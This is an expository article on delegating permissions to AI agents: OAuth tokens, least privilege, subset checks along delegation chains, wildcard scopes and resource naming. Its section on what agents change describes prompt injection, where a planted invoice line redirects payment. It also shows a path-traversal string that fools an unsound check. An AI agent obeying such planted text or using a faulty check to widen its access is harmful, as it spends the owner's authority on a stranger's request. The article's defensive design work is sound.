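# Authorization scopes for AI agents and the subset rules that check delegated permissions

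## Grants, tokens and delegation to an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it, for example by opening files, sending email or paying bills. The files and accounts belong to a person or an organization, and the agent works under permission the owner has delegated to it. This original permission is called the grant. An authorization scope states the limits of a permission, such as which folders the agent may read. Agents often hand part of a job to other agents, along with part of the permission. A system uses a subset rule to check whether the permission an agent passes on lies within the permission it received.

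Most of the mechanisms for delegating permissions to an AI agent were developed before AI agents existed. Many come from OAuth, a standard that lets one online service get limited access to a person's data on another.

### One access token, from consent to use

Without a standard for delegated access, a person who wants one service to use her data on another has to give the first service her password for the second. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this causes. The outside application must store the password, typically in plain text. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can't limit which data it uses or for how long. She can revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which also cuts off all the others. A break-in at any one application exposes all the data the password protects.

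OAuth replaces the shared password with a separate credential, the access token, and defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, often an ordinary user. The client is the application that wants access. The authorization server issues access tokens after the owner approves. The resource server holds the data or performs the action, and it checks the token sent with each request. One company may run both servers. An AI agent that calls an outside service is a client.

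In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. In the most common version of the procedure, the printing service sends her browser to an authorization server that the photo site trusts. She signs in there, so the printing service never sees her password, and she approves the request. The authorization server sends her browser back to the printing service with a code. The printing service then contacts the authorization server directly, proves its identity, submits the code and receives an access token.

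The token is a string of characters that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. In OAuth, a scope is a list of named permissions. The printing service sends the token to the photo site with each request for a picture, and the site validates it. Some tokens are only references that the site uses to look up what the owner allowed; others contain the permission itself and a signature that the site can verify. If the token is valid and its scope covers the request, the site sends the photo.

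A token can also carry less than the owner approved. Hardt counts this as one of the benefits of the design: an authorization server may issue an access token that is more restrictive than the approval behind it. (OAuth's own term "authorization grant" refers to the code, or another credential that represents the owner's approval, and not to the permission itself.)

### Acting for the user and acting as the user

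The printing service acts for the owner under its own name, but an agent that enters her password on a sign-in page acts as the owner, and the site has no direct way to tell the two apart. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, South (2025) argues that delegation should replace this kind of impersonation. A delegated agent proves what scope it has received and remains identifiable as separate from the user. With impersonation, nobody can tell from the service's records whether the user or the agent took an action. South adds that agents that operate a web browser bypass the controls services have built into their programming interfaces, because they use pages meant for people.

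In September 2026, Amazon and Meta had a dispute over Muse, a personal agent Meta had just released that can open a browser, fill in forms and make purchases. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported on September 20 that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant and had then blocked Muse from the site.

Amazon said that Meta never sought permission, that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and that Muse can open account pages and order histories when a user tells it to, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon also objects that Muse does not identify itself while it browses. Amazon's terms require agents to include a short identifying text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from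 its marketplace*.

When it launched Muse, Meta stated in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. A second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse checks with the user before buying something or sending an email. For a connected service such as email, users choose whether Muse may only read their messages or also send them.

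Both accounts can be true. Keeping the password away from the model makes the agent less likely to leak it, but Amazon still receives a session with the customer's sign-in and all of that customer's powers. If the customer has told Muse to buy one pushchair and nothing else, that limit exists only in Meta's software, and Amazon cannot check it. Amazon would learn from the identifying text that an agent is present, but not who authorized the agent or for what, and any program could send the same text. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares the requirement to having visitors state their names at a door that nobody watches.

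Proper delegation would need Amazon's cooperation because Muse would need a token that Amazon's servers accept. The owner's consent is necessary but may not be enough, since the resource server also controls which clients it serves. Amazon maintains that the choice of which clients to serve belongs to the merchant. It also has commercial reasons for its position: it earns $68.6 billion from advertising, and a shopping agent could in theory bypass the advertisements. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported on November 25 that the companies were negotiating but had no deal yet, and that search results and advertising were major issues.

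### Least privilege, lists and capabilities

The usual guide to how much permission a program should hold is the principle of least privilege, which says to grant only what the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles. An airline described in the same paper illustrates the principle. A reservation agent needs to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but not to print the full passenger list. The airline may want to withhold that power so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

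Systems can record such permissions in an access control list kept with the object or in a capability kept by the holder. A file's access control list might name Ana and Ben, and the system checks whether the requester is on it. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may have access to the object it names. The difference matters most when Ben wants an assistant to read the file for him. Someone who controls the list must add the assistant to it, whereas Ben can pass on a capability himself, even if the system has no record of the assistant. This is convenient for Ben but makes it harder to find out later who has access. An OAuth access token resembles a capability because the client presents it as proof of what it may do. Some other tokens also let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting a server.

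The classic argument for capabilities comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler a license to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license to write there, and the billing information was lost.

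The user had no right to overwrite the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right to carry out the user's request. According to Hardy, this happened because the compiler held authority from two sources, its license and the user who ran it, and had no way to state which one it was using. The operators first added a way to switch between the two, but some of their programs needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to write there.

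### What agents change

The printing service runs code written in advance, so its makers can list the permissions it needs. An agent chooses its actions as it works, and its instructions may be a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a spoken comment. South contrasts such instructions with the button clicks and forms of ordinary software, which give a clear record of what the user meant to allow. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable at deployment. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

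Agents also read text that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will process, such as a line in a supplier's invoice that directs payment to a different account. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* lists retrieving sensitive data and executing unintended commands as likely results. Much like Hardy's compiler, the agent holds the owner's authority and may apply it to a stranger's request. A language model is, if anything, a harder case, because it receives both the owner's instructions and the stranger's content as text and does not reliably keep them apart. This is a strong reason to place the limits outside the model, at an enforcement point, which is the component that allows or refuses each request.

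An agent may also start several others, each of which calls tools or further agents. South warns that this produces complex chains of authorization without clear mechanisms for narrowing the scope at each step. South considers existing OAuth frameworks effective inside a single organization when the agent acts while its user waits, but says they may fall short when an agent crosses organizational boundaries or continues working on its own.

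Asking the owner to approve every step is a weak remedy. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. Approving everything in advance avoids the requests but conflicts with least privilege. A workable compromise is for the owner to approve one fairly wide grant and for software to narrow it for each subtask, but this only helps if something checks the narrowing.

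### Ana's grant

Suppose Ana, who handles a company's accounts, wants an agent to review the year's finances and pay some outstanding bills. For one hour, she lets an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among other agents, read files under /finance/2026/ and pay supplier invoices of up to 500 euros each. The orchestrator lets a reader agent access only the third-quarter folder and lets a payer agent make payments of up to 200 euros each.

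| Agent | Files it may read | Supplier invoices it may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Everything under /finance/2026/ | At most 500 euros each |
| Reader | Everything under /finance/2026/q3/ | None |
| Payer | None | At most 200 euros each |

Ana is the resource owner, acting for her company. The orchestrator is the client, and the file store and the payment service are resource servers. The orchestrator's token is the parent, and the reader's and payer's tokens are its children. The orchestrator can obtain the child tokens from the authorization server through token exchange, or derive them itself if its token is of a kind that allows this. Specialists call either process attenuation, which means narrowing.

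The payer's token should not allow a payment of 350 euros, even though Ana's grant would have let the orchestrator pay that invoice. The reader should likewise be denied access to /finance/2026/q2/. A faulty or manipulated orchestrator might try to give the payer a limit of 600 euros, or a token that lasts beyond Ana's hour. A subset check should reject both, because they exceed what Ana allowed. But Ana's limit of 500 euros applies to each invoice, and she has set no limit on the total, so twenty payments of 500 euros within the hour, 10,000 euros in all, would be within her grant.

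## What it means for one permission to lie within another

A limit of 200 euros lies within a limit of 500 euros, but most permissions have several parts, and a system that checks them needs one definition that works for every part. The usual definition treats a permission P as the set of requests it allows, written [P]. P covers another permission C when [C] is a subset of [P], meaning P allows every request that C allows. Ana's grant covers the payer's permission because she allows every supplier payment of up to 200 euros. It does not cover a limit of 600 euros, which would allow a payment of 550. Every permission covers itself, so an agent that passes on all of its authority satisfies the rule. Sometimes neither of two permissions covers the other, as with the reader's and the payer's.

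*A Note On SPKI's Authorisation Syntax* (Bandmann and Dam) defines coverage this way for SPKI, a 1990s framework for putting permissions into signed certificates. Niyikiza (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents in the Internet-Draft *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a proposal to the body that publishes the OAuth standards. A request in this draft consists of a tool and its arguments, such as a payment tool with a payee and an amount.

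The drafts use "subsumes" in opposite directions. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, writes that the wider permission subsumes the narrower one, while Niyikiza writes that the narrower constraint subsumes the wider one. A programmer who reads one draft with the other's definition in mind would build the check backwards. The word "covers" avoids this problem.

### Sound and complete checks

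Systems compare two permissions by comparing their descriptions, such as one path with another or one limit with another. They can't compare lists of the requests each permission allows, because those lists are usually infinite. Ana's grant, for example, includes every file under /finance/2026/, even files that nobody has created yet. Comparing descriptions requires rules about what they mean. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for agent systems, gives the example of "read customer case 123", which is narrower than "read all support records". A program can't tell this from the words alone. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, likewise conclude that the ordering of scopes depends on the domain, and they leave it to whoever designs the policy.

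A check on descriptions is sound if it accepts only children that the parent covers, and complete if it accepts every such child. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a check that refuses everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

An unsound check is a security hole. For example, a check that accepts any path whose text begins with /finance/2026/ will accept /finance/2026/../payroll/. Two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file store opens /finance/payroll/. An agent under an attacker's influence could use this to give itself access that Ana never granted. Niyikiza warns that an enforcement point that does the comparison incorrectly provides no containment. An automated search of that draft's rules for sets of values has found no errors in cases with up to eight constraints and eight values. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the rules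 are correct for larger cases.

An incomplete check refuses legitimate work. Bandmann and Dam prove that a fast check for SPKI is sound and show where it is incomplete. In Ana's terms, suppose a parent has two entries, "read q2" and "read q3", and the child has one, "read q2 or q3". The two permissions allow the same requests, but the check refuses the child's because no single parent entry covers all of the child's entry. If the two permissions swap places, the check accepts. Expanding every list into separate entries would solve the problem, but the number of entries multiplies, so a permission with two lists of two values becomes four entries.

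Bandmann and Dam instead restrict the language so that a list can't contain two compound entries that begin with the same word. The parent would then also have to be written as "read q2 or q3". Their check is complete for permissions in this form, and all the examples in SPKI's documents already follow this form.

Niyikiza accepts some incompleteness to keep the rules simple, and refuses any combination of constraint types that the rules do not list. For example, a child that may pay exactly 100 or 200 euros fails under a parent with a range of up to 500 euros, even though that range includes both amounts. Such refusals are safer than wrong acceptances, but they also carry a security risk. Niyikiza observes that when the limit on chain length is too low, agents are pressured to reuse a broader token instead of narrowing it. A check that refuses too many reasonable children would create the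 same pressure.

### Each limit has its own direction

Narrowing a permission can mean lowering one number and raising another. Suppose Ana had also required suppliers to have been on file for at least a year, excluded one supplier, and asked for an invoice number with every payment. The orchestrator could then narrow her grant for the payer like this:

| Part of the permission | Change that narrows it | Parent | Child |
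|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Fewer | Read, pay | Pay |
| Upper limit | Lower | At most 500 euros | At most 200 euros |
| Lower limit | Higher | Supplier on file for at least 1 year | At least 2 years |
| Exclusions | More | Not supplier A | Not supplier A or B |
| Required elements | More | Invoice number | Invoice number and order number |
| Expiry | Earlier | 11:00 | 10:30 |

The directions differ because a request needs to match only one of the allowed values but must meet every condition, so adding a value lets more requests through and adding a condition lets fewer through. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed mandates that limit what an agent may do, combines both directions in the rule Σ′ ⊆ Σ and Γ′ ⊇ Γ, where Σ is the set of calls the parent permits, Γ is its set of conditions, and the primes mark the child's versions. *Mandato* also prevents the child from automatically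 taking an action that needs a person's confirmation under the parent.

A program that assumed a smaller number always means a narrower permission would let the payer reduce the one-year requirement to six months. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes a public registry that lists, for each kind of condition, which change tightens it. A verifier must reject any condition whose name is not in the registry.

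Comparing permissions part by part is sound when a request must satisfy every part. If each of the child's limits falls within the parent's matching limit, any request that meets the child's limits also meets the parent's. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposed authorization system for agents, compares purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and the number of further delegations allowed. In its example, an orchestrator may let a formatting agent transform a confidential contract summary and send it to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an external web address as a destination, the system refuses the delegation. Ana's grant needs a separate comparison for each action, because the folder limit applies only to reading and the amount limit only to payments.

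### Missing limits and denials

Leaving out an allowed action narrows a permission, but leaving out a limit widens it. If the payer's token gives no maximum amount, it allows a payment of 5,000 euros. Asor treats a missing constraint as no bound, so the child must keep or tighten every constraint the parent has. Hassan also forbids dropping a constraint. The principle is at least as old as SPKI. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) compares a permission that names only a file server with one that also names a directory. The permission without a directory gives access to every directory on the server.

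Niyikiza adds a stricter rule. Once a parent limits any argument of a tool, requests may include only the arguments that the parent names, and the child must name exactly the same ones. If the child named another argument, it would allow requests that the parent does not. If the parent has no constraints on a tool, the child may add any constraints.

A simple comparison can also fail when the parent policy contains a denial. According to *Policy evaluation logic*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, an explicit denial overrides any statement that allows the same action. For example, a parent policy might allow reading under /finance/2026/ but deny reading under /finance/2026/payroll/, while the child contains only the first statement. A comparison that looks for each of the child's statements in the parent accepts the child, even though the child can read the payroll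 and the parent cannot.

A policy allows A minus D, where A is the set of requests that its "allow" statements match and D is the set that its "deny" statements match. Removing something from D can therefore expand what the policy allows. One sound rule requires the child's A to lie within the parent's A and the child's D to contain the parent's D. This rule is incomplete because it rejects some valid children, such as one that may read only /finance/2026/q3/ and omits the payroll denial, even though that child could never reach the payroll folder.

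### Refuse, cut down or check at use

Suppose a mistake or a prompt injection leads the orchestrator to request a child token that can read everything under /finance/ and pay up to 1,000 euros per invoice. Ana's grant covers neither permission. A system can keep the child token within her grant in three ways.

The simplest response to a request for too much authority is to refuse it. The orchestrator gets no token and must ask again for less. *AgentCap* (2026), another proposed authorization system for agents, treats a request that would widen authority as malformed, not merely denied. If the job needs more authority, Hassan requires a new root delegation with the owner's visible consent.

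The second way is to cut the request down to its overlap with the grant, which gives a token for reading /finance/2026/ and paying up to 500 euros. If R is the request, the result allows [P] ∩ [R]. This is the widest permission that both P and R cover, which mathematicians call the meet, or greatest lower bound. Ellison et al. describe the calculation for SPKI, where the overlap of two validity periods runs from the later start to the earlier end. If there is no overlap, as with a request for a personnel folder, the calculation fails. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the infrastructure calculates the overlap between the parent's scope and the scope of the child's role, so the agent does not decide the result. The calculation can also test coverage, because P covers R exactly when the overlap is R itself.

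The third way leaves the child's terms unchanged and applies every ancestor's conditions when a request arrives. The payer's token may state a limit of 1,000 euros, but a payment of 800 euros still fails because Ana's limit is 500. Similarly, a program that temporarily takes on a role in AWS can do only what both the role's policy and the policy for that session allow. UCAN, a format for tokens that holders can delegate, tests its policies against the arguments of the request. All the tokens in a UCAN chain must be valid at that moment, so the chain works only between the latest start and the earliest expiry. Macaroons, tokens to which each holder can add conditions, also work this way.

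| Method | Child token | Payment of 400 euros | Payment of 800 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None | Not possible without a new request | Not possible |
| Cut down | Read /finance/2026/, pay up to 500 euros | Allowed | Refused |
| Check at use | Read /finance/, pay up to 1,000 euros | Allowed | Refused under Ana's limit |

Cutting down and checking at use allow the same requests in this example, but they have different weaknesses. Checking at use tests each request against each set of conditions instead of comparing two descriptions, so the problem of incomplete checks does not arise. But the child token overstates what its holder may do, and an enforcement point that reads only that token would allow the 800-euro payment. Cutting down produces an accurate token, but the payer may have planned for broader permission and discover the difference halfway through its work.

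Refusal is less convenient, but it makes the excessive request visible. It seems the better default for payments and deletions, since a request beyond the grant may be the first sign that someone has manipulated the orchestrator. Cutting the request down to what the grant allows suits routine cases where each role has a standard scope that is often wider than the task.

Systems can also combine the methods. In Asor, the holder builds each child permission as the overlap of the parent permission and the request, but the enforcement point still checks every link and refuses a chain if any child grants more than its parent. This check matters because a compromised orchestrator could skip the overlap step.

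The methods also handle changes after delegation differently. Ibrahim and Li calculate an agent's access from the current record of delegations and scopes, so the agent loses access at the next check if a condition on its delegation no longer holds. *AgentCap* compares each child with a snapshot of the parent's constraints from the time of delegation and separately checks whether anyone has revoked a token in the chain.

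### Why coverage holds along a chain

The payer might pass part of its permission to another agent, which might do the same. The root token is T₀, the next is T₁, and so on to the leaf token Tₙ. If each token covers the next, then T₀ covers Tₙ, however long the chain is.

The proof is by induction. A chain with one token satisfies the claim because T₀ covers itself. Suppose that T₀ covers Tₖ. If Tₖ₊₁ allows a request, then Tₖ allows it because Tₖ covers Tₖ₊₁, and T₀ allows it because T₀ covers Tₖ. So T₀ covers Tₖ₊₁, and repeating this step extends the result to the end of the chain. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) includes this result for agent skills that call other skills.

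The proof needs a sound check at every link, because if a system wrongly accepts one child, the proof fails for that child and may fail for everything below it. The proof also covers only a single path from root to leaf, not what several children can do together. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore adds a separate rule that the budgets of children working at the same time must not add up to more than the parent has left.

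The root can cover the leaf even when a link between them has widened the permission, so the converse of the result is false. Suppose the orchestrator, which may pay up to 500 euros, gives the payer a limit of 200, and the payer gives a further agent a limit of 400. Ana's grant covers the last token, so a verifier that compared only the root and the leaf would accept it, and the orchestrator's limit of 200 euros would have no effect. Hassan requires the verifier to compare every adjacent pair and to reject the whole chain if any pair fails.

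## Scope strings, hierarchies and wildcards

OAuth's original way to describe permissions is a list of names. A client that wants a token can send a scope parameter such as `files:read payments:create`. Hardt's framework, RFC 6749, defines the value as case-sensitive strings separated by spaces, so `Files:Read` and `files:read` are different scopes. A string may contain any printable ASCII character except a double quotation mark or a backslash. Each string adds to the access requested, and the order of the strings makes no difference.

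The framework has no standard list of scope strings, so each authorization server defines its own. The server may ignore part or all of the scope a client requests, as long as it tells the client which scope the token has.

### The refresh rule

An authorization server may issue a refresh token along with the access token. The client exchanges this longer-lasting credential for new access tokens without going back to the owner. The client can name a scope in each request. Hardt sets OAuth's original subset rule, which is that the request must not include any scope the owner did not originally grant. If the client names no scope, it gets the original one.

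The set of requested scope strings, R, must be a subset of the granted set, G (R ⊆ G). Suppose Ana's orchestrator holds `files:read` and `payments:create`. It can refresh its token with `files:read` alone, but the server returns an error if it also requests `files:delete`.

This check is sound if each string has the same meaning in both lists. A token allows every operation that any of its strings allows, so removing a string can never add an operation. If R ⊆ G, then G allows every operation that R allows.

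Software can get even this simple rule wrong. A post on the developer forum of F5, a maker of network software, *OAuth refreshing the access token scope bug*, describes a server that had granted "A B C" and would refresh the token only when the request contained that exact text. It refused "A", "A B" and even "C B A". The server was apparently comparing text when it should have compared sets. This mistake gives nobody extra access, but it prevents a client from getting a narrower token.

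A client that refreshes with a narrower scope can ask for the full scope again later, because Hardt's rules require any replacement refresh token to have the same scope as the old one. In *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, a 2024 discussion on the OAuth working group's mailing list, one participant pointed out that the vendor Curity narrows the refresh token too. Another replied that the specification is clear whatever a vendor does. An orchestrator can therefore give another agent a narrowed access token, but should keep the refresh token to itself.

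### When one scope implies another

In many services, permission to change a file includes permission to read it. M(`files:read`) is then a subset of M(`files:write`), so a token with `files:write` covers one with `files:read`. A subset check on scope names is incomplete because it rejects the narrower token when the string `files:read` is not in the parent's list.

Some GitHub scopes include others. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, `user` includes `user:email`, so if an application requests `user`, `gist` and `user:email`, GitHub saves only `user` and `gist`. A program that searches the token's list for `user:email` will not find it, although the token gives that access. Sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) refuses a calling agent unless the token contains the exact required string, which works only where no scope implies another.

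The remedy is to expand each of the parent's strings into everything it implies and then look for the child's strings in the expanded list. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, requires servers to account for such hierarchies. But someone has to write the hierarchy down, because a server can't reliably infer it from the names. GitHub's `repo` scope covers both `repo:status` and `read:repo_hook`, though only the first begins with `repo`. GitHub describes `repo` as full access to repositories, yet has a separate `workflow` scope for adding or updating the files that control automated jobs.

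Companies also follow different naming conventions. Google's `drive.readonly` is narrower than `drive`, but Microsoft's `Files.Read.All` is wider than `Files.Read` because it covers every file the user can access, not only the user's own. A checker that assumed longer names were narrower would be correct for Google but would wrongly accept `Files.Read.All` as a subset of `Files.Read`.

Some services publish enough data to calculate the hierarchy. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used Google's tables, which list the scopes that authorize each of 23,852 methods (the operations a program can call). `adsense` and `adsense.readonly` are unrelated by name, but the first covers the second because it authorizes every method the second does. Of the 8,952 pairs of scopes Xu compared, 5,879 authorize the same methods, 996 have one scope that is strictly wider, and 2,077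 have neither scope covering the other. Comparing names would miss the coverage in the first two groups, which make up about 77% of the pairs.

These figures are counts of methods and don't account for which data a method can reach, as Xu acknowledges. Google's guide to Drive labels lists both `drive` and `drive.file` as scopes that allow an application to read and modify the labels on files. But `drive` reaches all of a user's files, while `drive.file` reaches only those that the user has opened or created with the application. A subset checker that compared only the methods for labels would let a child exchange `drive.file` for `drive`. A method table can therefore rule out that one scope covers another, but it can't confirm coverage on its own.

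### Wildcards in the Agent Delegation Chain draft

Another approach is to design scope names so that a program can tell from the text what each one covers. Asor's draft does this for tokens that agents pass to one another. A scope has at least two segments, separated by dots. Each segment starts with a lowercase letter and continues with lowercase letters, digits, underscores or hyphens. The last segment may instead be an asterisk, which stands for everything below that point.

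A scope without an asterisk covers only itself. To test a wildcard, the verifier removes the asterisk and checks whether the child's scope begins with what is left, including the dot. If the parent's scope is `crm.*`, the child's must begin with `crm.`.

| Child's scope | Result under `crm.*` | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `crm.read` | Covered | Begins with `crm.` |
| `crm.x.y.z` | Covered | A wildcard reaches any depth |
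| `crm.x.*` | Covered | Everything below `crm.x.` is also below `crm.` |
| `crm` | Not covered | No dot, and too short to be a valid scope |
| `crmx.read` | Not covered | The fourth character is x, not a dot |
| `*` | Malformed | No segment before the asterisk |
| `crm.re*` | Malformed | The asterisk replaces only part of a segment |
| `crm.*.read` | Malformed | The asterisk is not at the end |

A common error is to remove the dot along with the asterisk. The verifier then compares against `crm` and accepts `crmx.read`, which may belong to a different application. A verifier that finds a malformed scope must reject the whole token before it compares anything.

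The draft bans asterisks in the middle of a scope string, which keeps the comparison simple. As a result, two wildcards either nest, like `crm.*` and `crm.x.*`, or have no names in common. If `crm.*.read` were valid, it would overlap with `crm.sales.*` at `crm.sales.read` without either covering the other, and a verifier would need more complicated rules.

The draft's check is sound and complete over names. It could fail only if several parent scopes together covered a child wildcard that none of them covered alone. This can't happen, because infinitely many names begin with `crm.`, and any finite list of narrower scopes leaves some of them out. A parent with `crm.read` and `crm.write` therefore does not cover `crm.*`, even if reading and writing are the only operations the customer database offers today.

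The grammar does not handle implied scopes. `crm.write` does not cover `crm.read`, and `crm.read` does not cover `crm.read.contacts`. A designer can get some of the same effect by choosing names that nest. Ana's file store might define `files.read.finance.y2026.*`, which covers `files.read.finance.y2026.q3.*`, so the orchestrator can narrow its access for the reader. (The `y` is there because a segment can't start with a digit.) Existing services would have to rename their scopes first. GitHub's `repo` has only one segment, Microsoft's `Files.Read` has capital letters, and Google's full scope strings are web addresses with colons and slashes, so a verifier would reject all three as malformed.

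### When a scope changes its meaning

A service can change what a scope string allows without changing the string. Google lists `cloud-platform` as a scope for many of its cloud services, and describes it as permission to see, edit, configure and delete a user's Google Cloud data. If Google added a service that accepted the same string, an application that already had the scope could use it there too, unless Google asked the user to consent again.

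Comparing scope strings cannot detect a change in what a string allows. Suppose Ana approves `files:read`, and the file store later extends that scope to include deleted files and old versions. When the orchestrator refreshes its token with the same string, the rule R ⊆ G accepts the request. Any child token with `files:read` also gains the new access. The parent token's permissions still cover the child's, but both now exceed what Ana approved.

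A service can avoid the problem by giving each new power a new string, so that old tokens do not include it. It could also store the definition that the owner saw and ask for consent again when the definition changes. These approaches require extra scopes or extra consent requests. Wildcards make the problem harder to avoid, because a grant of `crm.*` includes `crm.export` as soon as someone creates that scope. However, the owner can at least see from the asterisk that the grant is open-ended, which is not clear from an ordinary name.

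### Ana's grant in two real scope lists

Suppose Ana's company keeps the folder /finance/2026/ with Google or Microsoft. The forum post *How to limit the scope to access Google Drive* reproduces Google's descriptions of the scopes she could choose, and Microsoft's reference pages describe the Microsoft ones.

| Scope | What it allows | Compared with Ana's folder |
|---|---|---|
| Google `drive` | See, change, create and delete all the user's files | Adds every other folder and the power to change files |
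| Google `drive.file` | View and manage items opened or created with the application | Can leave out other folders, but adds the power to change files |
| Microsoft `Files.Read` | Read the user's own files | Adds all her other folders |
| Microsoft `Files.Read.All` | Read every file the user can access | Adds colleagues' files that she can open |

None of the four matches her grant. Microsoft builds its permission names from a resource, an operation and an optional constraint, as in `Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy`, which lets an application manage only the applications it created or owns. But the constraint is a general category, not the name of a folder.

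Microsoft does have a scope for selected folders. As Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026) explains, an administrator can give an application the `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected` scope and assign it a folder, including all the files inside. This fits the first half of Ana's grant well, but the choice of folder is recorded in the file store's settings, not in the scope string. If the orchestrator has the 2026 folder and the reader has only the third quarter, both hold the same scope. A check that compares only strings would treat their permissions as equal, even if someone had assigned the reader the payroll folder.

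GitHub's scopes would be a worse fit if the company kept its accounts in a private repository. The `repo` scope gives read and write access to every repository the user can access, and GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* states that an application can't limit its source code access to read-only. GitHub recommends a newer type of application with finer permissions.

Coarse scopes are also a problem for ordinary applications. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 218 applications from the marketplaces of Google, Trello, Slack and GitHub, and found that many needed only specific pieces of the data they could retrieve. It proposes a program, controlled by the user, that receives the data first and filters, anonymizes or summarizes it before the application sees it. The program can enforce a narrower limit without the service's cooperation, but it must hold the broad token itself. Microsoft instead limits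 the damage by refusing to grant agents certain high-risk permissions.

The payment half of the grant is harder to express. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can allow an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to sending Bob 100 dollars. A payment service could define strings such as `pay.max500` and `pay.max200`, but a check that compares names would treat them as unrelated, and the service would need a separate string for each combination of amount and supplier. A fixed string also can't express a limit that depends on the task, such as "pay the amount on this invoice", when the invoice is in another company's file store. OAuth's later authorization details put amounts and payees in separate fields, which a program can compare.

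### Naming the service a token is for

A scope such as `read` does not specify which service the client may use it with. If an authorization server issues tokens for both a file store and a payment service, the payment service might accept a token that the client intended for files. *RFC 8707*, a 2020 extension to OAuth by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, added a `resource` parameter with which the client names the service it wants to contact. Its value is a web address or other absolute identifier, usually the base address of the service's API, such as https://files.example.com/.

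The authorization server should then restrict the token's audience, meaning the services that may accept it. This also protects Ana from a dishonest service. If a token were valid at both the file store and the payment service, a dishonest file store could use it at the payment service, which would reject a token whose audience is the file store alone.

A client may name several services in one request, but the result can be wider than it expects. The request then means every scope at every service, which Campbell and colleagues describe as a Cartesian product. With the scopes `read` and `pay` and the two services, the orchestrator would be asking for four combinations:

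| | File store | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| `read` | Read files | Read payment history |
| `pay` | Probably no effect | Make payments |

Ana never agreed to let the agent read her payment history. The authorization server should remove scopes that a service does not need, and the extension encourages clients to name one service per token. In the extension's example, a user approves access to a calendar and a contact list, and the client obtains a separate token for each service, limited to the matching scope.

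Naming a service does not by itself limit access to particular files. Under the extension, clients should use the most specific address they can, including the part that identifies a customer when several customers share a server. The syntax allows a client to send https://files.example.com/finance/2026/. But the authorization server may replace that address with a more general one, and the extension does not require the file store to treat the audience as a folder limit. The subset rule is also looser for services than for scopes. Campbell and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to limit later requests to the services that the owner originally approved.

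### Scopes from different organizations

Since every authorization server defines its own scope strings, two organizations can use the same name for different permissions. One company's `invoices.write` might allow an agent to draft an invoice, while another's might allow it to approve one for payment. A check that compares only names would accept the second as a child of the first. It would also fail to match `invoices.read` with `bills:view`, even if both allow the same thing.

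Even within one company, a scope string can have two meanings. Microsoft's `Files.Read.All` lets an application acting for a signed-in user read only the files that user can read, but it lets an application acting under its own identity read any file in the organization. A verifier must check which kind of access a token grants before it compares the strings.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that systems struggle to enforce narrowing along a chain of agents because there is no shared vocabulary and no widely used token format for such chains. Without a shared vocabulary, it argues, a resource server can't mechanically run the check that should reject a child scope wider than its parent. Asor's draft offers a format and a precise rule for comparing strings, but it leaves the meaning of `crm.read` to whoever runs the customer database.

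A verifier can identify each scope by both its service and its string, and compare two scopes only when they belong to the same service. This prevents the false match between the two versions of `invoices.write`, but it also rules out every delegation that needs a different service's scope. To allow those delegations, the organizations have to agree on a translation table, which might state that `invoices.read` at one service covers `bills:view` at the other. People who know both services must check each entry, and check it again whenever either service changes what a scope allows.

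## Structured permissions and limits on arguments

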